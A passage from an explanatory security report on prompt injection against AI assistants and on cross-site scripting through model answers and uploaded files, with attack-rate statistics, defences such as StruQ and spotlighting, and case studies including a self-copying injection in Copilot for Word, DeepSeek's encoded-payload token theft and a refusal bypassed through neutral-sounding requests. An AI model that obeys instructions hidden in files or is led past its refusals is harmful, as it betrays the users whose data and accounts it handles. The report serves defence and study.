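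### Why 1% may not be a small number

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1%, it is about 10% over 100 attempts and reaches 63% after 1,000. Sending another file takes an attacker almost no effort, so a failure rate that would be excellent for a spam filter can be too high for a tool with access to someone's email.

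Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for very strong attacks on an older model. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%, so independence is a reasonable approximation for ten attempts but not for 100. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time, whereas at least one success in 200 independent attempts would be virtually certain.

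The curve flattens because some tasks are easy to attack and others resist almost every attack. In an extreme case, all five successful attempts against Opus 5 in the computer-use test came in the same one of the 14 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the chance of that would have been about one in 38,000. Repeating a failed attack on a resistant task gains little because later attempts tend to fail for the same reason as the first.

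The 63% figure therefore overstates the risk for people whose task resists the attack and understates it for everyone else. An attacker who finds a vulnerable task can also target it again. The average number of victims is the same whether or not failures are independent. If 10,000 people upload the same poisoned file to an assistant that fails 1% of the time, an average of 100 attacks will succeed, even if all the failures occur among people who asked for the same kind of summary.

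### Defences at the level of the model

Most of the recent improvement comes from training. OpenAI trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write prompt injections, then used them to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. The company continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra. The method can generate many new attacks, so it covers far more of them than a list of known bad phrases. But OpenAI's internal test of Astra also uses GPT-Red's attacks, so the 99.79% partly measures how well the model resists the kind of attacks it was trained on.

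Structured queries combine training with stricter formatting. In *StruQ* (2024), Chen, Piet and colleagues reserved special markers to separate instructions from data, and had the software remove those markers from incoming data. They then trained a model to ignore instructions in the data section, using examples that contained them. This reduced the success rate of simple handwritten attacks to close to zero. Attacks optimised by a program against the model still succeeded more often, because the model continued to read both sections as one sequence and only its training led it to treat them differently.

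Spotlighting requires no new training. The application marks the file's text throughout, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character, and the system prompt states that text with this character is never an instruction. This is harder for an attacker to get around than markers placed only at the start and end of a document, which can be imitated. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) and reported that it cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. Microsoft uses it in its products alongside a detection service called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

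Attacks designed to beat a specific defence succeeded far more often than these early numbers suggested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested such attacks on 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks, including spotlighting and StruQ. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of the majority had found success rates near zero. Those tests had mostly used attacks that predated the defence. Anthropic cites this study to explain why it no longer relies on fixed benchmarks alone.

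Injection classifiers are separate programs that examine text before the main model acts on it. Anthropic's probes, which work this way, reduced the stronger attacker's success against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts. But with 200 attempts, the attacker still broke each of the 40 scenarios at least once. The probes make an attack slower and easier to notice, which is useful if someone is watching. They helped Sonnet 5 much less than the other models, so a buyer can't assume that adding a classifier will cut every model's failure rate fivefold.

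A classifier can only assess text in the form it receives, so an attacker can encrypt an instruction and leave the model to decrypt it. This worked on Grok in August 2026, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), probably because the filters check only static text.

### A Word document that survived two fixes

A case from July 2026 shows how these defences fare in a product that offices already use. In En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy describes an employee who asks Copilot in Microsoft Word to draft a financial report and attaches a market analysis from outside the company as a source. Copilot follows hidden instructions in the analysis, changing figures in the report and copying the instructions into it. When a colleague later uses that report as a source, Copilot does the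 same again, without the original file.

The instructions were in small white text. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, explains that Word discards colour and font size before it passes a document to the model, so the model receives the instructions as normal text. The instruction to copy the hidden text was worded as a rule for tracking sources, which would be sensible in a report.

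Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March. The first fix, a new editing feature, went live on 3 April, and on 9 April Måløy confirmed that it stopped the original wording. The same day, a different instruction, to manipulate financial figures, got through. On 14 July, Microsoft moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. A day later, Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on GPT-5.6, the latest model available. When the post appeared on 28 July, 144 days after the first report, the attack still worked despite all of Microsoft's current protections.

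OpenAI had hardened GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red's injections. Måløy gives no success rate, so the attack may fail often, and one person's tests can't contradict OpenAI's averages. But they do show that a model with strong resistance to an automated attacker can still be successfully attacked in a major product. The first fix failed in a familiar way, by blocking a particular wording without resolving the underlying confusion. The attack is also hard for any defence to stop, because the user did ask Copilot to take figures and text from one document and put them into another.

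Måløy withheld the exact text and advised customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, review them before use and check the results before sharing them. Those precautions reduce exposure, but none fully solves the problem, and careful checking uses up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

### Can training make the risk tolerable?

People who expect training to be enough can point to how quickly models have improved. Fable 5.1's failure rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was about a sixth of Fable 5's, and GPT-6 Astra's on OpenAI's test was about an eighteenth of its predecessor's. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved injection for browser agents, after no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. On this view, injection will become like fraud or spam, which never disappear but which companies keep at a tolerable level. Training also lets the assistant keep reading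 anything and acting on it, which is what people like about these tools.

Others think the weakness comes from how people build these systems, and that better training can't remove it. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Eriksen, another expert in the article, said that users of AI browsers are delegating authority to systems that lack strong isolation or a clear permission model. mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a security blogger's reply to OpenAI's head of security, agrees that injection resembles malware but argues that more training and long lists of bad prompts won't help. OpenAI has conceded that the problem may never be fully solved.

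The blogger's claim is too strong. Training has clearly helped, and a model that follows one injection in a thousand is much safer than one that follows half of them. But the measured rate is not a guarantee. The rate for Opus 5 in coding rose from under 3% to over 90% when the attacker improved, and developers can't test against next year's attackers. Limits outside the model don't depend on that rate. An assistant with no access to a login token can't reveal it, whatever instructions a file contains. Designs such as Microsoft's FIDES limit actions in a similar way, by keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses them.

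How much the failure rate matters depends on what an attacker can gain from a single success. A rate of 0.1% may be tolerable for an assistant that only summarises public reports, but far too high for one that can read passwords and send email unsupervised. For protecting credentials, the case for limits in the system's design is therefore stronger than the case for relying on the model's training. Those limits do much less to prevent a misleading summary or an altered figure, because the assistant needs permission to write summaries and figures to be useful. To guard against these, the user depends on the model's training and on somebody checking its work against the source.

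## How can the model's answer run as code and take a session token?

The browser can run a script in the model's answer as soon as the chat page displays it, so the user can't prevent the harm by checking the answer against its source, as they could with a false figure. For the script to run, the file has to cause the model to write markup containing it, and the page has to insert that markup as live HTML instead of showing it as text.

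### How an answer becomes part of the page

Models usually format their answers in Markdown, a notation in which asterisks around a word make it bold. Browsers don't render Markdown, so code in the chat page converts it to HTML and inserts the result. Markdown can also contain HTML, which many converters pass through unchanged unless the developer turns the feature off or cleans the output. If the developer does neither, a script attached to an image or frame in the answer can run in the page with the same powers as in any other XSS attack.

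Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model in such attacks usually carries the attacker's text to a component that was already unsafe, in this case the code that displays answers, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. But the model does change what a defender can catch. In ordinary XSS, the attacker submits the script itself. Here, as *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* points out, the model produces the payload, so the text that runs can look completely different from the uploaded text, which is all that an upload scanner checks.

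*The Hidden Risk of Corporate AI Models* (Hensitskyi, 2026) describes a penetration test in which the answer from an AI editing assistant bypassed a web application's existing protection. Hensitskyi typed a script into a document, where the editor treated it as harmless text, then got the assistant to write it out again as real code in a "Proposed changes" panel. The assistant refused direct requests to do this but complied after a series of neutral-sounding ones. The browser ran the script, which sent the session ID to an outside server. Hensitskyi typed the instructions in this test, but in a real attack the victim might paste or load a document containing them.

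### The DeepSeek case

Rehberger found the DeepSeek flaw in November 2024 by asking the chatbot for a list of common XSS test strings. The chat page ran part of the response as code instead of displaying it. This alone was of little use to an attacker, because the script ran only in the browser of the person who had typed the request. To reach someone else, an attacker had to put the instruction in material that person would give the chatbot, such as a document, which DeepSeek let users upload for analysis.

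Rehberger next used the browser's developer tools to find out how DeepSeek kept users logged in. According to Embrace The Red, an attacker needed only a single token stored in the chat site's localStorage to take over a session.

The uploaded plain-text file contained instructions for the model to decode a string and write only the result, with no comment or code formatting. The string was in Base64, a standard way to represent data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Rehberger encoded it because a recognisable script often triggers a web application firewall, which filters out requests that resemble known attacks, and often makes the model refuse. The ban on code formatting mattered because the page would probably have displayed a code block as text.

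DeepSeek's model followed the instruction and wrote an HTML frame containing a script. The chat page inserted the frame, and the script read the login token and displayed it in a pop-up, along with any cookies that scripts could read.

Every check on the file could have worked correctly and still not stopped this attack, because the file was plain text and contained no HTML. If the page had encoded the model's answer, the user would have seen a line of odd-looking code and kept the token, even though the model had followed the injected instructions.

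The post's title mentions "account takeover", but the demonstration only displayed the token on the screen and didn't send it to another server. Rehberger describes sending it as an easy addition. That is probably right, since a script that can read a token can usually send it somewhere, but a policy limiting the addresses the page could contact might have blocked this, and the demonstration didn't test that. DeepSeek had no obvious channel for security reports, so Rehberger used the app's general contact form. After a few messages, the company fixed the flaw a day later.

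### How the script reaches somebody else

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify the DeepSeek case as reflected XSS because the payload comes back in the response. If the application saves the answer, the attack becomes stored XSS and can run again for anyone who opens the conversation. The attacker can then type the prompt themselves and doesn't need a file.

Lena, a customer-service chatbot on Lenovo's website, could be made to write an answer that ran as code. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a prompt of about 400 characters that began with a question about a laptop and then asked for the answer in HTML, with an image at the end. The image didn't exist, and when it failed to load, code attached to it sent the browser's session cookies to the researchers' server. Lenovo's server saved the answer in the chat history, so if the attacker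 asked for a human, the code would run again in the support agent's browser. With that agent's cookie, the attacker could log in to the support system without a password and perhaps read other customers' chats. The researchers thought an attacker might also be able to run system commands, but they didn't try any. In Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In*, Lenovo said it had fixed the flaw without putting customers at risk.

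Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations run on their own servers, had a flaw (CVE-2025-46719) that attackers could exploit without the model misbehaving. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9f4f-jv96-8766* (2026), Open WebUI checked each message for the opening text of a frame used to show files from its own server. If it found that text, it displayed the entire element as live HTML, so an attacker could include the expected text and add a script to the same element. The script ran when anyone opened the shared transcript, and it could read the access token in localStorage. An administrator's token gave an attacker far more access than a normal user's, because administrators can add Python functions that run on the server. Version 0.6.6 fixed the flaw.

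In June 2026, the security firm Quarkslab described a chain of flaws that its testers had found in a customer's production system and then rebuilt in a mock medical assistant. A typed prompt made the model include a script in its answer. The script could run because the site had no adequate Content Security Policy (CSP), and it could read the login token, a JWT, because the site kept the token in a cookie without the HttpOnly flag. On its own, this affected only the tester's conversation. But each conversation had a predictable web address, and the server never checked whether the person requesting it was the owner, so an attacker could send the link to a doctor or an administrator. If an administrator clicked it, the attacker could take over the platform.

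It is risky to dismiss a script that runs only in the attacker's own chat. In Quarkslab's chain, a separate and rather ordinary bug, a missing ownership check, made it possible to use such a script to take over the system.

### A bank transfer as the attacker's input

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes the closest later case to DeepSeek. A customer of a business bank tested its new AI assistant, which could look up transactions and add payees. The customer asked it to add a payee whose name contained HTML, and the chat page displayed part of the name as a live element. A filter blocked the best-known way to attach a script to an image but missed an obscure one, and the first script ran within two minutes.

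The researchers then put the payee's name in a PDF invoice, in white text on a white background. A victim who uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee would trigger the script. The PDF also included a request that the assistant repeat the whole name so that the user could "verify" it. The request got past the prompt-injection safeguards more easily than a direct order, perhaps because repeating an unusual name before adding a payee is sensible.

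The second version used bank transfers instead of a file. The researchers sent their company's account two transfers of one cent each, with half of the payload in each payment reference. European payment references allow only 140 characters and forbid angle brackets, which HTML requires. These limits would keep a normal banking site fairly safe, but the researchers replaced the forbidden characters with short codes, and the model decoded them and joined the halves. A customer who asked for the month's transactions could then trigger the script. This version was less complete than the PDF attack because the demonstration repeated some of the instructions in the user's request. The researchers were wary of sending too many test transfers through a live banking system.

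The script sent requests to the bank from inside the victim's logged-in session, retrieved the account's email address and sent it to an outside server. Neither version copied a session token. Positive Security considered multi-factor authentication, such as a code from the customer's phone, the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

The bank at first classified the flaw as affecting only the person using the chat, a mistake that would also have hidden the danger in Quarkslab's chain. Positive Security corrected the classification, and the bank had fixed the flaw two days after the original report.

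In *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me*, the researcher ferreiraklet used a model's answer to take a token from the browser while testing an AI dashboard for property businesses. A flaw in another part of the service let any user rename another customer's business. The researcher put markup in the name and, acting as the victim, asked the assistant an ordinary question about the business. The assistant included the name in its answer, and the script in the markup ran and sent an access token, valid for 30 days, to the researcher's server.

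The cases differ in both the input and what the test demonstrated:

| Product | Source of the attacker's text | Uploaded file? | Credential or access exposed | What left the browser in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Text file | Yes | Login token in localStorage | Nothing |
| Lenovo's Lena | Typed prompt | No | Session cookies, including support agents' | Session cookies |
| Open WebUI | Message in a shared transcript | No | Access token in localStorage | Nothing; a pop-up appeared |
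| Quarkslab's customer | Typed prompt | No | Login token in an unprotected cookie | The tester's own session cookie |
| Business bank | PDF or payment references | In one version | Live banking session | An email address |
| Property dashboard | Name in a business record | No | 30-day access token | The access token |

Only two of the six involved an uploaded file. A company that carefully scans uploads but trusts its own database would have missed the property dashboard attack. The main defence is better placed in the code that displays the answer, because all of these inputs pass through it.

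### Cleaning the answer

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers this failure. It applies whenever an application passes a model's output to another component, such as a browser, database or command line, without enough checking. OWASP advises developers to treat the output like text from any user, which might be hostile, and to encode it for the place where it will appear.

Encoding text for a web page replaces characters such as angle brackets with codes that the browser displays as text instead of interpreting as markup. The bank chose this fix, and when Positive Security retested the assistant, its answers always seemed to be encoded. Before the fix, only some had been. The researchers guessed that starting with a short, simple image tag made it more likely that the rest would be left unencoded. If so, the encoding may have depended on what the model wrote, which would make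 it unreliable as a security check.

Encoding everything would also remove the formatting that people like in chat answers. A chat page that keeps this formatting usually needs a sanitiser. This program reads the HTML, leaves harmless elements such as bold text and tables, and removes scripts and the attributes that trigger them. Hensitskyi recommends the widely used sanitiser DOMPurify.

The sanitiser has to run after the Markdown conversion. A Markdown link can have a script as its address, and before conversion there is no HTML element for the sanitiser to find. The property dashboard's converter was even riskier, because its developers had invented a notation that turned words and brackets in the model's answer into HTML elements, including any scripts attached to them. A sanitiser placed before that step would have found no HTML to clean. Developers also shouldn't alter the HTML after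 cleaning it, because a later step can make harmless text executable again.

Cleaning can also come too late. Chat tools usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how Microsoft 365 Copilot wrapped dangerous markup in a code block, but only after the answer was finished. By then the browser had already processed an image tag and requested the image from a URL containing part of the victim's email. The attack began with a link instead of a file and took mail data, not a session token, but the timing error could affect any tool that displays answers this way. Varonis advises cleaning the output as the tool displays it.

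Searching for bad strings is weaker than allowing only known good elements. The bank's filter missed an obscure attribute because browsers support many attributes and the list changes. Open WebUI made the opposite mistake by searching for a good string and then trusting everything around it.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian list telling the model never to write HTML as a possible defence, but don't think anyone should rely on it. They tested similar instructions against a different attack, in which text planted in a concert review is meant to make an assistant fetch an internal web address. Strict rules in the system prompt cut the attack's success rate on GPT-oss from five out of ten to zero, but on Llama 3.3 it rose from six out of ten to ten out of ten. Ten trials per model is a small sample. A sanitiser avoids this inconsistency because it applies the same rules whatever the model has read.

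### When a page is supposed to run HTML

Some tools let users run web pages that the model has written, such as a small game or an interactive chart. Removing the scripts would stop these pages from working. ChatGPT runs them in a sandboxed frame, a restricted area with a separate web address, so that their scripts can't read the main page.

Researchers at the security firm Parameter got around this in October 2026. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) reports that the weakness was in a maths library that another feature had loaded into the main page, not in the frame itself. The library accepted messages about its on-screen keyboard without checking which frame had sent them, and those messages could contain HTML. The sandboxed page sent HTML that the library inserted into the main page, where it created a new frame with ChatGPT's own authority.

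ChatGPT also had a content security policy, which blocked scripts written directly into the page but allowed scripts from a few outside sites, including YouTube. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) explains that one YouTube address could return code chosen by the attacker, which the browser then accepted as a YouTube script.

The victim only had to open a shared conversation and, in the most reliable version, click "Preview" once. The script then used the live session, without copying a token, to list the victim's recent chats, open a private one and send a small part of it to the researchers. The attack involved no uploaded file, and Parameter used its own test accounts. OpenAI fixed the flaw within eight days.

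A CSP would still have made most of the earlier attacks harder. The bank had no CSP to stop its page from loading a script from an unknown server, and Quarkslab's testers blamed the lack of a proper policy for letting their script run. Hensitskyi recommends a policy that forbids inline scripts and limits the addresses a page can contact. But stolen data can still leave through a site the policy allows. Copilot's policy allowed images from Bing, so Varonis passed the stolen text on through a Bing feature that fetches pictures from other sites.

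For this reason, Quarkslab put output handling first among its fixes and treated the CSP as additional hardening. The Hacker News similarly concludes that, in ChatGPT's case, blocking YouTube alone would still have let an untrusted page insert HTML in the main site.

### A familiar bug under a new name

Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth place in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent, especially those involving agents, and notes that the category now also covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in an answer. A vote by practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking and data on 7,714 incidents determines the rest, so the lower rank doesn't show that these flaws have become rare.

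Flaws that let a model's answer run as code may be hard to count. MITRE has a separate entry for unchecked output from generative AI, *CWE-1426*, but tells analysts to look first for a well-known underlying weakness. GitHub's advisory for Open WebUI accordingly lists the flaw as ordinary cross-site scripting, so a search for AI-specific weaknesses would miss it.

New cases still appear in common software. *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), an advisory for users of the Drupal website system, reported in September that Drupal's AI chatbot module didn't clean some answers properly. An attacker had to plant the injection in the site's editorial content, and only uncommon configurations were vulnerable, so Drupal rated the flaw "moderately critical". A software update fixed the flaw without changing the model.

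## How can an uploaded file open as a web page and take a session token?

An uploaded file can also run as code without the model reading it. Many AI tools let people open an uploaded file through a link, a preview or a citation. If the browser treats the file as a web page on the tool's own site, a script in the file has the same powers as a script in the model's answer and can read a login token from localStorage. The attacker must get the file onto the site and get a victim to open it. Whether the script runs depends largely on how the tool and the browser determine the file's type.

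### Name, label and bytes

Software can judge a file's type from its name, its declared content type or its bytes. The name usually ends in an extension such as .txt or .wav. The declared content type is a label that the browser sends with the upload, and the server sends its own label when someone later opens the file. The bytes often begin with a signature, a fixed pattern that identifies the format. A WAV sound file, for example, starts with the letters RIFF, with WAVE a few bytes later.

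An attacker controls an uploaded file's name, upload label and bytes. WHATWG's *MIME Sniffing*, the standard for how browsers determine a file's type, tells browsers to ignore the extension of a file from the web because extensions are "easily spoofed". But Böck's talk on upload flaws, *Don't Sniff the MIME*, points out that web servers usually use the extension to choose the label they send with a file. The browser follows that label, so the attacker's choice of name can still determine how the file opens.

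An uploaded file can open as a web page when the upload check uses one of these signals and the display uses another. Böck gives the example of a file named ".jpg". The programming language PHP treats jpg as the file's extension, so a check that allows only images will accept it. But the Apache web server treats it as a hidden file with no extension and sends it without a content type. The browser then guesses the type from the bytes, and if they look like HTML, it displays the file as a web page.

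Checking a file's signature doesn't reliably identify its type either, because the signature covers only the start of the file. A polyglot file is valid, or accepted, as two different types. For instance, an attacker can add HTML to the end of a real sound recording. An audio player plays the recording and ignores the rest. A browser that receives the same file labelled as HTML shows the audio data as gibberish, then reaches the HTML and runs any script in it.

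### Papers that review themselves

Many servers label files with the wrong type or none at all, so browsers guess the type from the contents, which is called content sniffing. Early browsers did this very liberally. According to *Internet Explorer facilitates cross site scripting* (2007), Internet Explorer treated nearly any file as HTML if certain tags appeared in its first few hundred bytes, even if the server had labelled it as something else. The post describes images and PDFs built to contain scripts, which Internet Explorer ran. A site that banned HTML uploads but allowed pictures was therefore still vulnerable. *Mime sniffing* (2009), by a developer of the Chromium browser, offered site owners only two defences: keep uploaded images on a different origin from the site's cookies, or make the browser download them.

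Adam Barth, Juan Caballero and Dawn Song studied the problem systematically in 2009. Their paper's subtitle, "How to Stop Papers from Reviewing Themselves", refers to an attack on the software that academic conferences use. In the attack, an author submits a paper that the reviewer's browser treats as a web page. When the reviewer opens it, a script in the file uses the reviewer's login to submit a glowing review.

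Szydlowski (2009), in *Review of the Symposium on Security & Privacy*, reports on Caballero's talk about the work. The researchers modeled how the major browsers classified files and how uploads were filtered in HotCRP, a conference review system, and MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. They then used a solver to search for files that a filter would accept as harmless but a browser would treat as HTML. Caballero demonstrated two such attacks. Internet Explorer and Safari were especially easy to fool because they accepted junk before the HTML.

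Turning sniffing off would have broken about 1% of web responses, so the researchers proposed two rules instead. A browser should never upgrade a file from a type that can't run scripts to one that can. The signatures for different types also shouldn't overlap, so that a file's opening bytes can't match two of them. Chrome adopted both rules, and Internet Explorer 8 adopted part of the scheme. The current WHATWG standard credits the research as its origin.

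Under that standard, a browser that receives a file labelled text/plain may treat it as binary data, but never as HTML. It can change an image label only to another image type. Hemsley, the standard's editor, wrote in 2012 that the algorithm had eliminated Internet Explorer's old search for HTML deep inside a file. Browsers still look for HTML when a file has no label, which is why the ".jpg" trick worked.

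These rules limit only the browser's guessing. They offer no protection if the server itself labels notes.txt as text/html.

HotCRP itself had a flaw of this newer kind. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25156*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, versions from October 2025 to January 2026 made browsers display every uploaded document. The developers had meant browsers to display only plain text, PDFs and three image formats, and to download everything else. If a reviewer opened an HTML document, it could run scripts with that reviewer's credentials. The 2009 paper had warned of a similar attack, but that one relied on the browser guessing the file type. A search of the documents on hotcrp.com found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

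### A sound file that opened as a web page

Open WebUI, the self-hosted chat interface, had a similar flaw in its speech transcription feature, which saves a copy of each uploaded recording and transcribes it. GCVE's *GHSA-M8F9-9WHG-F4XR* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-45315, in detail. The attacker's recording is a polyglot file with an HTML page after the sound, a name ending in .html and a label identifying it as WAV audio.

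| Step | What determines the decision | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A default setting that lets verified users transcribe audio | Let the attacker upload |
| Type check | The content type declared by the attacker | Accept the file as audio |
| Storage | The extension in the attacker's file name | Save it under a random name ending in .html |
| Serving | The extension of the saved file | Label it text/html and let the browser display it |
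| Display | The server's label | Build a web page and run the script |
| Access to the login | The page's origin, which is Open WebUI's own | Let the script read the token in localStorage |

The declared type and the extension contradicted each other, but no step compared them. Open WebUI replaced most of the file name with a random identifier, a common precaution that stops an attacker from choosing where a file is stored. But it kept the extension, the only part of the name that the attack depended on.

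A check for a WAV signature would also have accepted this file, because it starts with a valid WAV recording. The existing check would have accepted any bytes labelled as audio, so the researchers probably included working audio to keep the transcription step from failing.

The attacker then only had to send another user a link to the saved file. Clicking the link ran the script, which could send the token to an outside server and give the attacker access to the victim's account. The researchers confirmed that the attack worked in a test program that used Open WebUI's own upload and serving code.

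According to the advisory, any one of three fixes would stop the attack. One is for the server to check the file's declared type, then use it to choose the saved file's extension from a fixed list of audio types. The server would then save the attacker's file as .wav and label it as audio, so the browser would try to play it.

Another fix is to change how the server sends saved files, either by refusing to serve unexpected extensions or by adding two headers. One header forces a download, and the other, nosniff, stops the browser from guessing the file's type. Of the two headers, only the forced download would have helped in this case, because the server itself labelled the file text/html and the browser was not guessing.

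The remaining proposal is to move the login token from localStorage to an HttpOnly cookie. This would prevent the script from reading the token but, unlike the other two proposals, would not stop the script from running.

Changing the extension is the most direct fix, but it protects only the transcription feature. Changing how the server sends saved files also covers every other file saved in the same folder, including files from features added later. Version 0.9.3 fixed the flaw. Administrators who couldn't upgrade could withdraw the transcription permission from ordinary users.

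### Four related flaws in Open WebUI

Four other flaws led to the same result through different mistakes, and only one of them involved a wrong decision about a file's type.

| Flaw | File | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-46571 | HTML page | The server displayed it on the main site | 0.6.6 |
| CVE-2026-45318 | Excel or Word document | The page inserted a preview without cleaning it | 0.9.3 |
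| CVE-2026-56398 | SVG profile picture | A sign-in route skipped the check on picture types | 0.9.5 |
| CVE-2026-70486 | HTML file on a terminal server | The preview frame gave it the site's own origin | 0.11.0 |

According to OSV's *CVE-2025-46571* (2025), a user with few privileges could upload an ordinary HTML file containing a script to Open WebUI, and the script ran when someone opened the file. Checking whether the file's name, label and bytes matched wouldn't have prevented this, because all three could correctly identify it as HTML. Open WebUI should not have displayed the file as a page on its own site.

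The Office preview was vulnerable even though the uploaded file was a real spreadsheet or document. Browsers can't display these formats directly, so Open WebUI converted them to HTML and inserted the result into its own page. The browser could then treat text in a cell as HTML if it looked like HTML. GCVE's *GHSA-HCWP-82G6-8WXC* (2026) notes that Open WebUI already included the sanitiser DOMPurify but used it in only 9 of the 23 places where it inserted raw HTML. Three of the other 14 were exploitable file previews. The developers had fixed the Excel preview in version 0.8.0, but a later change reintroduced the flaw.

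The profile picture flaw depended on SVG, an image format that can contain scripts. Open WebUI normally allowed only PNG, JPEG, GIF and WebP pictures. But when someone signed in through an outside account, Open WebUI fetched their picture from a web address and guessed its type from the address's extension. GitLab's *GHSA-3wgj-c2hg-vm6q* (2026) explains that this route skipped the normal check, so an SVG could get through. A script in the SVG ran if another user opened the picture at its own address, but not if a page displayed it as an image.

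Researchers testing an AI tool for finding security flaws discovered almost the same problem in the pictures for webhooks, which let outside programs post to a channel. OSV's *GHSA-3856-3vxq-m6fc* (2026) lists that flaw as fixed in version 0.9.3. The sign-in route remained exploitable until version 0.9.5.

The preview frame was supposed to isolate the file. By default, a sandboxed frame gives the file its own origin and blocks scripts, but the page containing the frame can lift either restriction. W3C warns against lifting both when the file comes from the same site as the page, because the file can then remove the sandbox. Open WebUI lifted both in its preview of files on a terminal server, a machine where users and the assistant can run commands.

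An older preview in the same component had the safe setting. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3641* (2026), developers added the terminal preview later and hard-coded the unsafe setting, so the preview ignored the user's preference. The assistant could open this preview without a click from the victim. However, an attacker had to get the file written and displayed, through prompt injection or by deceiving someone. Installations without a terminal server weren't vulnerable.

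The same mistake appeared in at least two other parts of the program. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26193* (2026) describes it in content embedded in chat messages, which attackers could spread through shared conversations. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87995* (2026), published in September, a month after the advisory on file previews, describes it in a preview of programs running on a terminal server.

Open WebUI's developers usually already had the right defence but had not applied it everywhere. The advisory on Office previews suggests a shared component that always cleans HTML before inserting it, so that developers don't have to remember to do so for each new preview. The number of published flaws is weak evidence of whether Open WebUI is less safe than its competitors, because its public source code makes such mistakes easier to find than in a commercial chat service.

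### How a flaw rated 5.3 could expose an administrator

The HTML upload flaw is rated medium severity, at 5.3 out of 10. But according to OSV's record, if an administrator clicked a link to the file, the attacker would gain complete control of the administrator's account and could use it to run code on the server.

The rating is low partly because few people could open the file. By default, only administrators and the uploader had access. According to the record, this limits the impact. It reduces the number of possible victims, but they still include administrators, whose accounts are the most valuable to an attacker.

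The score uses version 4 of CVSS, the common standard for rating flaws. This version separates harm to the vulnerable system from harm to "subsequent" systems, and generally gives harm to subsequent systems less weight. The assessor recorded no harm to the vulnerable system and high harm to subsequent ones. This is defensible for XSS, because the script runs in the victim's browser, but it fits badly when the browser holds a token that controls the vulnerable system.

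Other assessors counted the harm differently. OSV's *CVE-2026-56398* (2026) rates the profile picture flaw 8.5 under the same version of CVSS, with high harm to Open WebUI itself. That flaw also let a script read the token after a user opened a file. The ratings differ in other ways, including how deliberate the victim's action has to be, but where the harm is counted probably explains much of the gap. OSV's *CVE-2026-45315* (2026) scores the audio flaw 8.7 under an older version of CVSS.

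An organisation that fixes only flaws rated "high" would have left the HTML upload flaw open. To set priorities, it needs to know who can open the file and what their token allows, and it can't learn either from the score alone.

### An HTML file behind a ChatGPT citation

ChatGPT once had a comparable flaw, which OpenAI has long since fixed. When ChatGPT quoted from an uploaded file, it added a citation icon that opened the original. Imperva's *XSS Marks the Spot* explains that the chat page loaded the file into a blob, a temporary object in the browser's memory, and opened it in a new window. A blob's address has the same origin as the page that created it, so an uploaded HTML file opened as a web page with the same access as ChatGPT's own pages.

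At first, ChatGPT's Content Security Policy (CSP) blocked the script in Imperva's test file. The policy allowed scripts that carried a nonce, a value the server is supposed to generate at random each time it sends a page. An attacker normally can't know the value in advance. But ChatGPT's nonce never changed, even for a different account on a different network. Imperva's researcher copied it into a new HTML file, and the script ran.

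This was still hard to use against anyone else. The victim had to upload the file, ask something that made ChatGPT quote from it, and click the citation. Sharing the conversation didn't help the attacker, because only the person who had uploaded a file to ChatGPT could open it.

The researcher got around this by using two more flaws. Any user could download the "knowledge files" attached to a public GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT. The server also let users set conversation data that they should not have controlled, including messages in the assistant's name and the details of those messages' citations. The researcher used this to create a shared conversation whose citations pointed to a malicious knowledge file. When a user of another account clicked a citation, the script ran. As with Quarkslab's medical assistant, weak access checks made the attack usable against other people.

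OpenAI removed the blob and made the citation open the file's download address directly. The researcher then found that a citation's web address could contain a script, and used this to develop a way to take over accounts. OpenAI fixed that within hours by allowing only ordinary web, email and telephone links in citations.

### Serving uploaded files safely

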